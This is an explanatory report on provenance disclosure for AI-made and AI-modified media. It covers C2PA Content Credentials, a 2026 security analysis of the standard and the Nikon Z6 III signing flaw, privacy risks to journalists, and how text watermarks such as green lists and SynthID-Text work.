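# Provenance disclosure for AI-modified content and human oversight

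## What provenance disclosure is and how it is meant to support human oversight

Provenance disclosure is the practice of telling people, or the software they use, who or what made a piece of content, from which sources, and how it was changed. It can take the form of a signed record inside a file, a hidden watermark, a visible notice such as "made with AI", or the source links in a chatbot's answer. Interest in it grew as AI systems began to produce pictures, speech and text that people cannot tell from human work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), for instance, found no evidence that participants could reliably tell from a face alone whether AI had made it. Disclosure is meant to help people catch more of AI's errors and fall for fewer manipulations by showing them where AI was used.

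In an invented example, a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a delivery van at the left edge. The picture desk replaces the van with more floodwater using a generative fill tool, which paints new pixels into a chosen area. The desk then asks a chatbot for a caption. The chatbot writes that residents waded home on Tuesday after the river reached its highest level since 1998, and it attaches a link to a page of the regional water authority. That page gives Tuesday's river level but contains nothing about 1998. The newspaper publishes the picture with the caption, so the added floodwater and the claim about 1998 could both mislead readers.

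In *Fact check*, Baig and Kietzmann (2026) traced a batch of AI-made and digitally altered pictures of Iran from an agency called SalamPix to the French agency Abaca Press, then through the databases of larger agencies to the Dutch service RTL Nieuws, *Der Spiegel* and their own employer, the German broadcaster DW. One picture had a routine agency caption about security forces opening fire in Tehran on a stated date, although the gunman in it had two different feet. The Dutch agency ANP removed roughly 1,000 Iran photographs because it suspected some of them.

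### The vocabulary

Much of the terminology in this area is unsettled. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reviews 49 American and European policy documents, 43 of them bills or laws. In some, "watermarking" meant a single hidden signal, while in others it meant every tracking method. "Disclosure" could mean either the act of announcing AI use or the announcement itself. But lawmakers used "content provenance" very consistently to mean information about a file's authenticity, origin and history of changes.

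Content is AI-generated when an AI system made all of it, and AI-modified when a person or device made it and an AI system then changed it. The flood photograph is AI-modified and its caption is AI-generated. Fábrega and colleagues instead count anything that includes a directly generated portion as AI-generated, so the whole photograph would count because it includes one generated van. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) discusses the European Union's separate icons for "AI GENERATED" and "AI MODIFIED".

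A mark is a machine-readable signal of AI involvement, such as a watermark in the pixels or signed data in the file. A label is a notice that a person can see or hear. A platform that finds a mark might not show its users a label. A citation links a sentence to a source. A detector either looks for a mark or estimates from the content alone whether AI made it, and its result means little unless the reader knows which method it used.

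Human oversight here means people's ability to notice, check and correct what an AI system has produced. *Content Credentials* (2025), published by the NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British partners, compares provenance information to a nutrition label on food because it helps people make informed decisions. Oversight also requires investigation and correction. A shopper who sees too much salt on the label can put the tin back, but a reader who sees "AI modified" under a newspaper's flood photograph still has to find out what changed and whether it matters, and then someone at the newspaper has to fix it.

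### Origin, integrity and truth

A careful viewer of the flood photograph would want to know where it came from (its origin), whether anyone has altered it since (its integrity), and whether what it seems to show really happened (its truth). Provenance tools deal with origin and integrity. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation law, notes that tools such as C2PA, the main open standard for signed provenance records, verify which device or program produced a file and that nobody has modified it since. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that validated provenance does not prove that content is true, and that how far to trust the content depends on how far one trusts the signer.

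An image can carry an AI watermark and still show a real event. AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) describes a sharp, widely shared picture of a US pilot kneeling before a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from a jet. The pilot had four fingers on each hand in the picture, and the news agency's fact-checkers found that the file contained SynthID, an invisible watermark used by Google's AI models. They also found a video of the same scene, satellite imagery that confirmed the location, and an earlier, blurry copy of the photograph that detection tools classified as real. Somebody had probably run a genuine photograph through an AI enhancer, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the watermark that the event never happened.

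People can also mistake genuine content for manipulated content. AFP (2025) reported that the chatbot Grok misidentified where a genuine news photograph of a girl in Gaza was taken, and users then accused the French newspaper *Libération*, which had published it, of manipulation.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **A person made the picture** | The Gaza photograph with its correct location | The same photograph with Grok's location |
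| **AI made or changed the picture** | The enhanced picture of the pilot in Kuwait | SalamPix's AI-generated street scene, offered as the aftermath of a missile strike in Tehran |

Knowing how a picture was made does not establish whether it is accurate, and the same picture can be accurate in some respects and false in others. AFP examined an altered image of a blaze near Erbil airport in Iraq. Iranian strikes had hit the area and there was a fire, as the image showed, but the flames and smoke were far smaller in the original.

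The origin of content still has some bearing on its truth. A tool that sharpens a blurry frame has to invent the detail it adds, so viewers who know the frame was sharpened know to distrust that detail. In January 2026, US federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis, and an AI-enhanced frame from a video of the shooting spread online. Roley points out in *AI-enhanced image depicting shooting of Minnesota nurse includes hallucinations* that one figure in the frame was missing his head. Pretti was holding a phone, which some people who saw the enhanced version mistook for a weapon.

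### Hashes, signatures, certificates and false positives

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from a file of any length. Changing a single pixel in a photograph produces a very different cryptographic hash, so anyone who has the old hash can tell that the photograph has changed, though not where or why. Fingerprinting tools mostly use perceptual hashes, which stay the same or nearly the same when somebody crops or compresses the picture, so they are useful for recognising copies.

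A hash alone does not stop a forger, who can alter the picture and compute a new hash. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a digital signature gives stronger protection. The signer keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to sign the photograph together with its metadata (descriptive data such as the time and place of capture), and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that photograph and metadata. If the desk then paints out the van, the old signature no longer matches. NIST compares the signature to notarisation, because the signer has attested to the metadata but the metadata may still be wrong. A camera can also sign a picture that AI inside the camera has already altered.

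A public key is only a long number and does not identify the newspaper that uses it. To link a key to its owner, a third party called a certificate authority issues a certificate stating that the key belongs to a named person, company or device. The reader's software keeps a list of trusted authorities and accepts the keys they certify. The weakness is that an attacker who breaks into an authority can issue valid certificates in somebody else's name.

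Detectors work statistically, and their false positive rate is the share of genuine items they wrongly flag. Even when this rate is low, most of the items a detector flags can be genuine if AI-made items are rare. DW receives about 140,000 agency images a day, according to Baig and Kietzmann. Suppose that 100 of them are AI-made, and that a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent catches 90 of the 100. It will also flag about 1,400 genuine images, so only about 6 per cent of the images it flags will be AI-made.

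### Honest error and deception

Nobody at the invented newspaper meant to deceive, and real cases like this are common. According to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026), the US cable channel MS NOW broadcast a portrait of Pretti in which AI editing had broadened his shoulders. The channel told the fact-checking site Snopes that it took the picture from the internet without realising it was edited.

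Chatbots add unintended errors about provenance. In 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism showed seven chatbots ten pictures by photojournalists and asked for the location, date and source of each, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. All seven failed to identify the pictures' provenance correctly, AFP reported. Those models are now old, but Full Fact's fact-checkers began asking newer ones similar questions in February 2026 and also got wrong origins for war footage.

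Other alterations look deliberate. OECD's *White House Uses AI to Alter Protester's Image, Sparking Misinformation Controversy* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, an arrested protester. She had been calm, but the White House published a version in which she was crying, without disclosing the change.

Provenance disclosure depends on somebody's cooperation. Young and colleagues call signed metadata "ideal for well-intentioned actors", but note that malicious actors can easily remove it, and expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no marks. Only honest makers can be relied on to leave a mark. Some deceivers will also leave one because a commercial tool adds it automatically and they do not know it is there or do not bother to remove it. Disclosure is therefore likely to help most against honest error, less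 against careless deceit, and very little against a prepared forger.

### The case for disclosure as five claims

The argument that disclosure supports oversight is a chain, and each claim in it relies on those before it.

1. People who use AI to make or change content, or the tools they use, mark its involvement (marking).
2. The mark survives editing and reposting, and is hard to fake (survival).
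3. It reaches the person who is judging the content (delivery).
4. It improves that person's judgement (judgement).
5. The person then checks what needs checking and can get an error corrected (correction).

For the flood photograph, the fill tool must record the edit, the record must survive the newspaper's publishing system, and the reader must see a notice. The reader must then conclude that part of the picture is artificial, not that there was no flood, and must have a way to find out which part and to complain.

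Any step in provenance disclosure can fail even when the others work. Marking can go wrong even when everyone is honest. In November 2026 the *New York Times* told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 because its AI features could lead to metadata that identifies their photographs as AI-generated, according to Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026). Disclosure failed at the delivery step in a case that the fact-checkers at Annie Lab (2026) examined. They could still detect Google's watermark in heavily reprocessed copies of a falsified image on X and on Yahoo! News Taiwan, yet Taiwanese media had cited the image as real.

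Provenance disclosure can worsen viewers' judgement as well as improve it. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who makes one trivial edit to an authentic photograph with an AI fill tool, then uses the resulting AI mark to discredit the whole picture. The mark is accurate, but a viewer who sees only "AI" and no indication of where the edit lies will draw the wrong conclusion. Interpretations of experiments on labels need to account for this possibility.

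Whether news outlets correct mistakes depends on whether they have the time and habit of checking. RTL and DW removed the SalamPix pictures and published explanations only after others had raised the alarm. German law generally allows outlets to trust that material from established agencies is authentic, and since DW receives 140,000 images a day, it is hard to see how it could avoid relying on the agencies.

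Small weaknesses compound along this chain of five claims. If, for illustration, each claim held in 80 per cent of the cases where the previous ones did, all five would hold in about 33 per cent of cases (0.8⁵). Making one claim hold every time would raise that only to 41 per cent. People also catch errors without disclosure, as DW's checkers did when they zoomed in on lettering that belongs to no language, a familiar sign of AI. Disclosure should therefore be judged by how many more errors people catch with it than without it.

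### Citations

The same argument applies to the chatbot's caption, but the steps differ. Marking means that the chatbot links what it writes to a source. Survival means that the link still works and leads to the page the chatbot actually used. The newspaper has to keep the link where editors and readers can open it, and the page has to help them judge the sentence. Somebody also has to read the page, notice that it doesn't mention 1998, and cut the clause.

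A citation is supported if its source states or implies the sentence it is attached to, and faithful if the model used that source to produce the sentence. A citation can be faithful without being supported. The chatbot may well have taken Tuesday's river level from the water authority's page, but that page does not support the comparison with 1998. A citation can also be supported but not faithful, if the model writes a correct sentence from what it learned in training and then attaches a page that supports it.

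Unlike marks such as watermarks, which only indicate where content came from, a citation that supports a claim gives the reader evidence for it, though that evidence is only as good as the source. But readers can't tell whether a citation supports the claim without opening the link, so the case for citations depends even more than the case for marks on people checking.

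## Content Credentials: a signed record of where a file came from

Content Credentials are histories that cameras, editing programs and AI generators write into a file and sign, so that other software can check them later. According to the news page of C2PA, the coalition that maintains the standard, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon joined in 2024, and TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026. Content Credentials bear on the first two claims in the case for disclosure: that tools mark AI's involvement, and that the mark survives and is hard to fake.

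### From the camera to the newspaper

Suppose the photographer of the flooded street used a camera that supports Content Credentials. When the camera takes the picture, its software writes a set of short statements about it, called assertions in version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification (C2PA, 2026). One names the camera model, another holds a thumbnail, and another contains a cryptographic hash of the image data. C2PA's implementation guidance requires every standard manifest to state whether the software created the content or opened an existing file for editing.

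The software then hashes each assertion, lists the hashes in a document called the claim, and signs the claim with the camera's private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, which the camera embeds in the file. If possible, the camera also sends the signature to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that signs it again together with the current time. In simplified notation, where H is a hash function and a₁ to aₙ are the assertions:

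- Claim: C = [H(a₁), H(a₂), …, H(aₙ)], where one assertion contains H(image data)
- Signature: S = Sign(camera's key, C)
- Timestamp: T = Sign(authority's key, [H(S), time])

Altering a pixel changes the hash of the image data. Updating the assertion that records this hash changes the assertion's own hash, which then no longer matches the one in the claim. Changing the claim requires signing it again with the camera's key. The timestamp depends on the signature but not the reverse, which an attacker can exploit.

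The signer is a device or program, not the photographer. Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA's trust list has been meant for hardware and software, and the standard leaves people's identities to outside specifications. A claim separates "created" assertions, which the signer vouches for, from "gathered" assertions, which it only passes on. Anything a person types in belongs with the gathered assertions. If the picture desk stored the chatbot's caption as one of these, the signature would protect the clause about 1998 from alteration, even though nobody had vouched for its accuracy.

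The desk now opens the photograph in an editing program and replaces the van with floodwater. The program validates the camera's manifest, keeps it as an "ingredient" of the new file, and records the validation result. It then writes and signs its own manifest, which states that the program opened an existing picture and changed it with generative AI. The standard also lets the program mark the region it edited.

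Tim Bray (2025) showed real examples of these records in a presentation for IPTC, a standards body for news media. An ordinary photograph from Google's Pixel 10 phone had the source type "computationalCapture". After the phone's Magic Eraser tool used generative AI to remove something, the source type was "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia". An image from ChatGPT had "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", the type for content made entirely by a model.

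The editing program's manifest contains a hash of the new pixels. The camera's hash describes pixels no longer in the file, so a reader's software compares the image only with the newest manifest. The software can still verify the camera's signature on the older manifest. But the reader has to rely on the editing program's recorded result to know that the camera's manifest matched the picture when the desk opened it. The old manifest is still worth keeping because the camera's thumbnail shows the van.

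When the newspaper exports a smaller copy for its website, the publishing system has to write a third manifest for the resized pixels. C2PA recommends, but does not require, that programs carry over the manifests of ingredients and declare whether their list of edits is complete. C2PA also states in its security considerations that the standard does not protect against somebody removing the manifests altogether.

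### Exact hashes, watermarks and fingerprints

C2PA calls the hash of the image data a hard binding because it matches one exact file and no other. The hash cannot cover a whole JPEG, because the manifest that contains the hash is stored inside the file, and the hash would have to cover its own value. The standard therefore lets software leave parts of the file, called exclusion ranges, out of the calculation. Anyone can change the bytes in these ranges, and the hash will still match.

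A hard binding also breaks for harmless reasons. If the newspaper's website compresses the photograph without updating the manifest, the hash no longer matches, and the reader's software cannot determine whether somebody tampered with the picture or attached the wrong manifest.

Soft bindings are meant to let a reader's software recover a manifest that a platform has stripped. The desk's software can hide a watermark in the pixels that points to a copy of the manifest in an online repository, or it can store a fingerprint of the picture alongside that copy. The reader's software can then read the watermark, or compute the fingerprint again, and look the manifest up. A soft binding cannot replace the hash because it tolerates changes to the picture. For example, the flood photographs with and without the van might well have matching fingerprints.

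C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) recommends combining embedded records, watermarks and fingerprints, since people can strip the records and defeat the watermarks, and fingerprint matching is only probabilistic. It also advises users not to take screenshots of signed files or re-export them through tools that remove metadata. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the field, watermarks and manifests are most useful together when the watermark leads back to the fuller record, and less useful when both repeat the same claim.

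### What a validator checks, and what that proves

A program called a validator checks the credential. It finds the newest manifest in the flood photograph, verifies the signature on the claim, compares each assertion with its hash in the claim, checks the ingredients, and compares the image data with the hard binding. It also checks whether the signer's certificate leads back to an authority on its trust list.

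Validation gives a manifest one of three grades. A "well-formed" manifest follows the rules of the format. A "valid" one also has an intact signature from a certificate that was in date and that the validator has not found to be revoked. A "trusted" one also has a certificate that leads back to the trust list. Forgers can issue their own certificates and produce valid manifests, so a "valid" grade alone does not establish who signed.

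The official trust list is short, with only 26 certificates when the blogger Sean Goedecke wrote about it. SoftwareSeni's *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* explains that C2PA used an older, interim list while building its certification scheme, then froze that list in January 2026. C2PA also encourages validators to let users add other lists, so the same photograph can be trusted in one program and only valid in another.

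Timestamps matter because certificates expire. If the manifest has a trusted timestamp, the validator checks whether the certificate was in date when the camera signed. Otherwise it checks whether the certificate is in date today, so the manifest stops being valid once the certificate expires. The validator ignores a defective timestamp and adds an informational code to its results instead of reporting a failure. Bray's slides list the Pixel 10's timestamp as "untrusted", the term C2PA uses when the time-stamping authority is not on the validator's list.

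A trusted credential on the flood photograph therefore proves that a program with a recognised key signed these statements, and that nobody has changed the protected bytes since. It does not prove that the statements are true, that the program recorded every edit, or that the street was flooded. C2PA's guiding principles limit the specification to checking whether assertions belong to the file and are "correctly formed, and free from tampering". Goedecke points out that somebody could photograph an AI image on a screen. The camera would then sign an accurate record of taking a picture.

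Google (2025) built its Pixel 10 around this limited meaning. It separates media with verifiable proof of how it was made from media without such proof, rather than dividing media into "AI" and "not AI".

### The 2026 security analysis

In April 2026 a team based mainly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, published the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) concluded that C2PA "should not yet be relied upon" for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They report that the full study covered version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of C2PA's certification scheme. It included a formal-methods analysis, which searches mathematically for ways an attacker could defeat a protocol's security guarantees. The team says its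 conclusion also applies to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

One of the researchers works for the NSA, which had published guidance in favour of Content Credentials the year before. Another, Neal Krawetz, had long criticised C2PA in public. The team judged the standard against five goals. C2PA promises only the first two, but the researchers argue that any provenance system needs all five.

| Goal | What validators should be able to do | Does C2PA promise it? |
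|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Detect tampering with the credential | Yes |
| Weak file integrity | Detect changes to the file outside the exclusion ranges | Yes |
| Timestamp agreement | Arrive at the same signing time as the device that signed | No |
| Validator consistency | Agree with one another, given the same version and trust lists | No |
| Strong file integrity | Detect changes anywhere in the file | No |

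**Timestamps.** Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can swap it. Somebody could delete the timestamp from the flood photograph, send the camera's old signature to a trusted authority a year later, and attach the new timestamp. As long as the camera's certificate has not expired, every check passes and the year-old photograph appears to be new. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so the swap can only make pictures look newer than they are, but passing off old pictures as new is a common deception. The researchers altered the date on a test image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site displayed the false date without any warning. They propose putting evidence of the time inside the signed assertions, where an attacker could not swap it.

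**Revocation.** When a thief steals a signing key, the certificate authority can revoke (cancel) the certificate, but this helps only if validators detect it. The C2PA standard calls for signing software to attach the certificate's status at the time of signing, which cannot reflect a theft discovered later. A validator could catch a later revocation by checking the status online, but the standard makes that check optional. Golaszewski and colleagues found that many conforming validators do not check revocation properly and that some accept certificates known to be compromised. They regard this as a failure of all five goals, since a thief with a working key can forge anything.

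C2PA makes the query optional to protect privacy. A validator that asks the authority about one certificate may reveal to an observer which picture somebody is looking at. Downloading the authority's complete list of revoked certificates reveals far less, but the standard forbids signing software from using such lists because they are large and slow to fetch. The researchers want the checks made compulsory and argue that these lists would protect privacy much better than individual queries do. Browsers and other software already handle large lists of this kind, so the objection about size looks weak next to the risk of accepting stolen keys.

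**Unprotected areas.** Google's Pixel 10 Pro placed a photo's GPS location in an exclusion range, which the signed hash does not cover. The researchers changed the location in one of the phone's photos, and Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, did not detect the change and displayed the false location. C2PA's specification does not hold the signer responsible for location data in a file's ordinary metadata, even where the hash covers it. Only a location that the signer puts in a created assertion counts as the signer's statement. A reader who sees a map pin beside a valid signature has no reason to suspect that the signer may not have vouched for the location.

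Some widely used validators reported an image as valid while others reported the same image as invalid, and their results could also conflict on whether AI had made it. The specification allows this because a validator needs to support only one version of the standard and may skip any part of a manifest that it does not recognise.

Content Credentials can fail validation after a certificate expires. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. C2PA uses timestamps to address certificate expiry, but attackers can replace the timestamps.

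The claim that C2PA fails every goal is accurate on the researchers' definitions, but it sounds worse than what they demonstrated. None of their examples involves changing protected pixels while keeping a valid signature from a properly working device. An attacker who got hold of the flood photograph could change its apparent date and, on some phones, its location, but could not put the van back without breaking the signature. This is still serious for a newsroom, because genuine pictures often mislead through a false date or place, as when Grok mislocated the Gaza photograph. An editor could reasonably treat a trusted credential as good evidence of which device or program signed a picture, and confirm the date and place by other means.

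### The Nikon Z6 III

In the summer of 2025, Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera with firmware version 2.00. Within about a week, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported a way to make the camera sign a picture it should not have signed. The flaw was in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several raw images into one. The camera accepted a raw image from another Z6 III without Content Credentials, merged it with its own, and signed the result.

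Adam Horshack, who found the flaw, first used a photograph of a screenshot. He then used AI to generate an image of a pug flying a plane and encoded it in Nikon's raw format. He inserted the data into a raw file from a second camera and ran that file through the Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the camera signed an exact digital copy of the AI image, and the image passed validation. Horshack did this without stealing a key or breaking the encryption, so the false record carried a genuine Nikon signature.

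Nikon's notice suspending the service, reproduced by RedShark News, gave no details of the problem. The suspension stopped owners from installing new certificates but did not affect those already on cameras. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But heise online's *Photo news* found that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still showed the signature on one of Horshack's AI images as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

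Stricter checking might not have caught every such image. Under C2PA's rules for online checks, a certificate still counts as valid for a picture if a trusted timestamp shows that the camera signed it before the revocation took effect. If a thief steals a key in November, this sensibly lets genuine pictures from September keep their credentials. But the rule works badly if the camera was already faulty in September, because forgeries signed that month also keep their credentials.

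### What C2PA has changed

The researchers report that version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. Version 2.3, which C2PA dates to 5 January 2026, lets software record which version of the standard it used to create or validate a manifest and which trust list it used to validate an ingredient. This addresses one cause of disagreement, since a validator can now identify which rules a manifest follows. But the fields are optional, and C2PA describes the version number in a claim as "purely informational". In version 2.3 the online revocation query is still optional, the main signature still does not cover the timestamp, and software may still exclude parts of a file.

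Version 2.4 followed in April 2026 but, according to Golaszewski and colleagues, addresses none of their concerns. C2PA's July 2026 guidance still lists 2.4 as the current version and directs readers who want to check a file to the Verify site, where the researchers had displayed a false date. The coalition's news page had listed no reply to the study by the end of July.

C2PA's certification scheme, the Conformance Program, began in June 2025 and covers validators, certificate authorities, and products that write credentials. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA's guidance calls a pass "an independent signal" that a product implements the standard correctly and meets a minimum level of security. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* goes further, stating that the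 scheme ensures products behave consistently.

Golaszewski and colleagues dispute both descriptions. They found that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves, that nobody examines the product's functions or source code, and that the scheme sets no security requirements for validators. They studied an early version, and later ones may be stricter. But the validators that gave contradictory results had passed certification, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee of consistency.

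The scheme also has assurance levels, which grade how securely a product creates and signs its records. Security Arsenal's *Google Pixel 10 C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) describes the Pixel 10 range as the first phones to reach Level 2. A high level helps against the kind of attack that defeated Nikon, in which somebody gets a legitimate signer to sign a false picture. It cannot protect data that the signer leaves outside the hash, and the photograph with the altered location came from a Pixel 10 Pro.

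The specification is still an industry one. In January 2025 guidance, the U.S. Department of Defense reported that the specification was on a fast track to become ISO standard 22144, but in April 2026 Golaszewski and colleagues still described it as neither a government nor an international standard.

Content Credentials do fairly well on the first claim in the case for disclosure where toolmakers cooperate, since a phone or an editing program can record the use of AI automatically. They do less well on the second, because the record survives only if every program that handles the file preserves it, and it is difficult to forge only if signing devices have no flaws and validators check for revoked certificates.

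### The danger to photographers and film-makers

A record that helps readers trace a picture also helps the police trace it. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, examines how provenance systems could be turned against the people who use them. It sets out seven adversarial scenarios involving identity disclosure, behavioural profiling and surveillance. According to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, the people most exposed are journalists, human rights defenders and documentary film-makers.

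Suppose a film-maker anonymously publishes footage of a police raid, shot with the same camera that signed pictures on her public website. If the camera uses one certificate for everything, anyone can see that a single device made both. Each further clip adds a time, perhaps a place, and a list of the software she uses. Researchers at a summit of SMPTE (2025), a society of media engineers, warned that field journalists may be in physical danger if credentials reveal who or where they are. Viewers also face a risk, because checking a credential online can leave a record of what they looked at.

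C2PA's specification strongly encourages toolmakers to let people control what a credential includes, but practice varies. Bray's slides describe the Pixel 10's credentials as "not optional", although the credentials identify the device only as "Pixel camera", not as a particular phone.

The standard also allows redaction. When the newspaper's editing program takes in the camera's file as an ingredient, it can delete assertions from the camera's manifest, such as the location. It must record which kind of assertion it removed, so that a reader can judge whether the removal was reasonable. It may not delete the list of edits or the hash of the image data, because the picture's history and integrity depend on them.

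Redaction works only on the manifest of an ingredient, so the film-maker needs a second program to sign a new manifest before she can release the footage safely. Redaction also leaves the signer's certificate in place, which may identify her camera.

An exclusion range is more convenient because, if the location lies outside the hash, she can delete it with any metadata tool and leave the signature intact. But anyone else can insert a false location just as easily, as the researchers did with the Pixel photograph. Golaszewski and colleagues would instead protect the whole file and use additional signatures to allow later redactions, so that a reader could tell an approved deletion from a forgery.

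Christian Paquin proposes hiding the certificate as well by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The film-maker could prove that nobody had altered her footage, that the signing certificate was valid at the time, and that a trusted authority had issued it. Paquin reports that this would fit the existing specification and that early prototypes look practical, though the details need more experiments. The authority's name would stay visible, which could narrow the search for the film-maker if the authority issued certificates only to members of one organisation.

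## Watermarks: how a hidden signal is placed in text and media

A signed record must be attached to a file, so the chatbot's caption loses any such record when an editor pastes the text into the newspaper's publishing system. A watermark is a pattern in the words, pixels or sound themselves, so people who copy the content also copy the watermark. The first claim in the case for disclosure is that tools mark AI's involvement, and watermarks extend this claim to plain text.

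### How software picks the next word

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software running the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the caption so far is "Residents", and the model gives "waded" a probability of 50 per cent, "walked" 30 per cent and "trudged" 20 per cent. The software takes a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "waded" if the number is below 0.5, "walked" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "trudged" if it is higher.

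Computers usually get such numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns a starting value, the seed, into numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same numbers. To watermark text, the provider computes the seed from a secret key and the last few tokens. Anyone with the key can later recompute the numbers from the text and test whether the words agree with them more often than they would by chance. The test works without the prompt or the model, and on any excerpt that is long enough.

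### The green list

An early scheme by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, is the easiest to check by hand. For each new token, the software takes four steps:

1. It hashes the previous token and uses the result as a seed.
2. It splits the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
3. It adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token, then converts the scores to probabilities.
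4. It draws the next token from these new probabilities.

Adding δ multiplies the weight of each green token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If "waded" and "walked" were equally likely and only "waded" were green, the probability of "waded" would rise from 50 to 88 per cent. If a red token had a probability of 99 per cent, a green alternative would rise only from 1 to 7 per cent.

Somebody who writes without knowing the lists will pick green tokens at a rate of about g, the green share of the vocabulary. Over T tokens, the number of green ones then has a mean of gT and a variance of Tg(1 − g), as with tosses of a weighted coin. If the text contains G green tokens, the detector works out how many standard deviations G lies above the mean:

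z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

If half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token passage contains 130 green tokens, then z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 4.24, a score that about one in 90,000 unmarked passages would reach. The same 65 per cent share over 50 tokens gives z = (32.5 − 25) / √12.5 = 2.12, which about one in 60 unmarked passages would reach. For a fixed share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the passage's length. At 65 per cent, a passage needs about 178 tokens to reach 4, the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use for illustration.

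"A Watermark for Large Language Models" reports a test of the scheme on about 500 passages of 200 tokens from a small open model, with δ set to 2. The passages contained about 160 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4 per cent of the passages. Most of those it missed were passages in which the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing text from its training data.

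Repetition can cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human journalist who writes the full name twenty times produces twenty green tokens from a single chance assignment. Counting each distinct pair of tokens only once fixes this.

### Marks that leave the probabilities alone

The green list changes how likely each word is, and a large δ can push the software towards poor word choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, working at OpenAI, had already designed a scheme without this drawback in 2022. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* explains that the software keeps the model's probabilities and replaces only the random draw with a keyed one.

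Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, give the exact rule. The key and the last few tokens determine a number R between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. If p is the token's probability, the software writes the token with the largest R^(1/p). For the caption, with invented values of R:

| Word | p | R | R^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| waded | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| walked | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
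| trudged | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The software writes "walked". After other words, or under another key, the values of R would differ, and over many draws the software would choose "waded" half the time, matching the probability the model gave it. This works because the token with the largest R^(1/p) also has the smallest value of (−ln R)/p. When R is uniformly random, that value behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. Among several such events, each comes first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate. The rates here add up to 1, so that share is p.

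The detector recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). An unmarked token contributes 1 on average, while "walked" in the table contributes 1.39. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal in a prototype built by OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner.

With one key, the scheme always produces the same answer to the same prompt, and a text that returns to an earlier phrase can get stuck in a loop. TextSeal, which Sander and colleagues developed at Meta, addresses these problems by switching at random between two keys.

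### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text keeps some real randomness by running a small knockout tournament for every token. In the version that Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, tested, the seed comes from the key and the previous four tokens. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round. Suppose the scores for the caption's next word are these:

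| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| waded | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| walked | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| trudged | 1 | 1 | 0 |

1. The software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats. Say it gets "waded" four times, "walked" twice and "trudged" twice.
2. It pairs them at random. "Walked" beats "waded", "trudged" beats another "waded", and the remaining two "waded" meet each other, so one goes through. "Walked" and "trudged" tie in the last pair, and a random choice sends "walked" through.
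3. In round 2, "waded" beats one "walked" and "trudged" beats the other.
4. In round 3, "waded" beats "trudged", and the software writes "waded".

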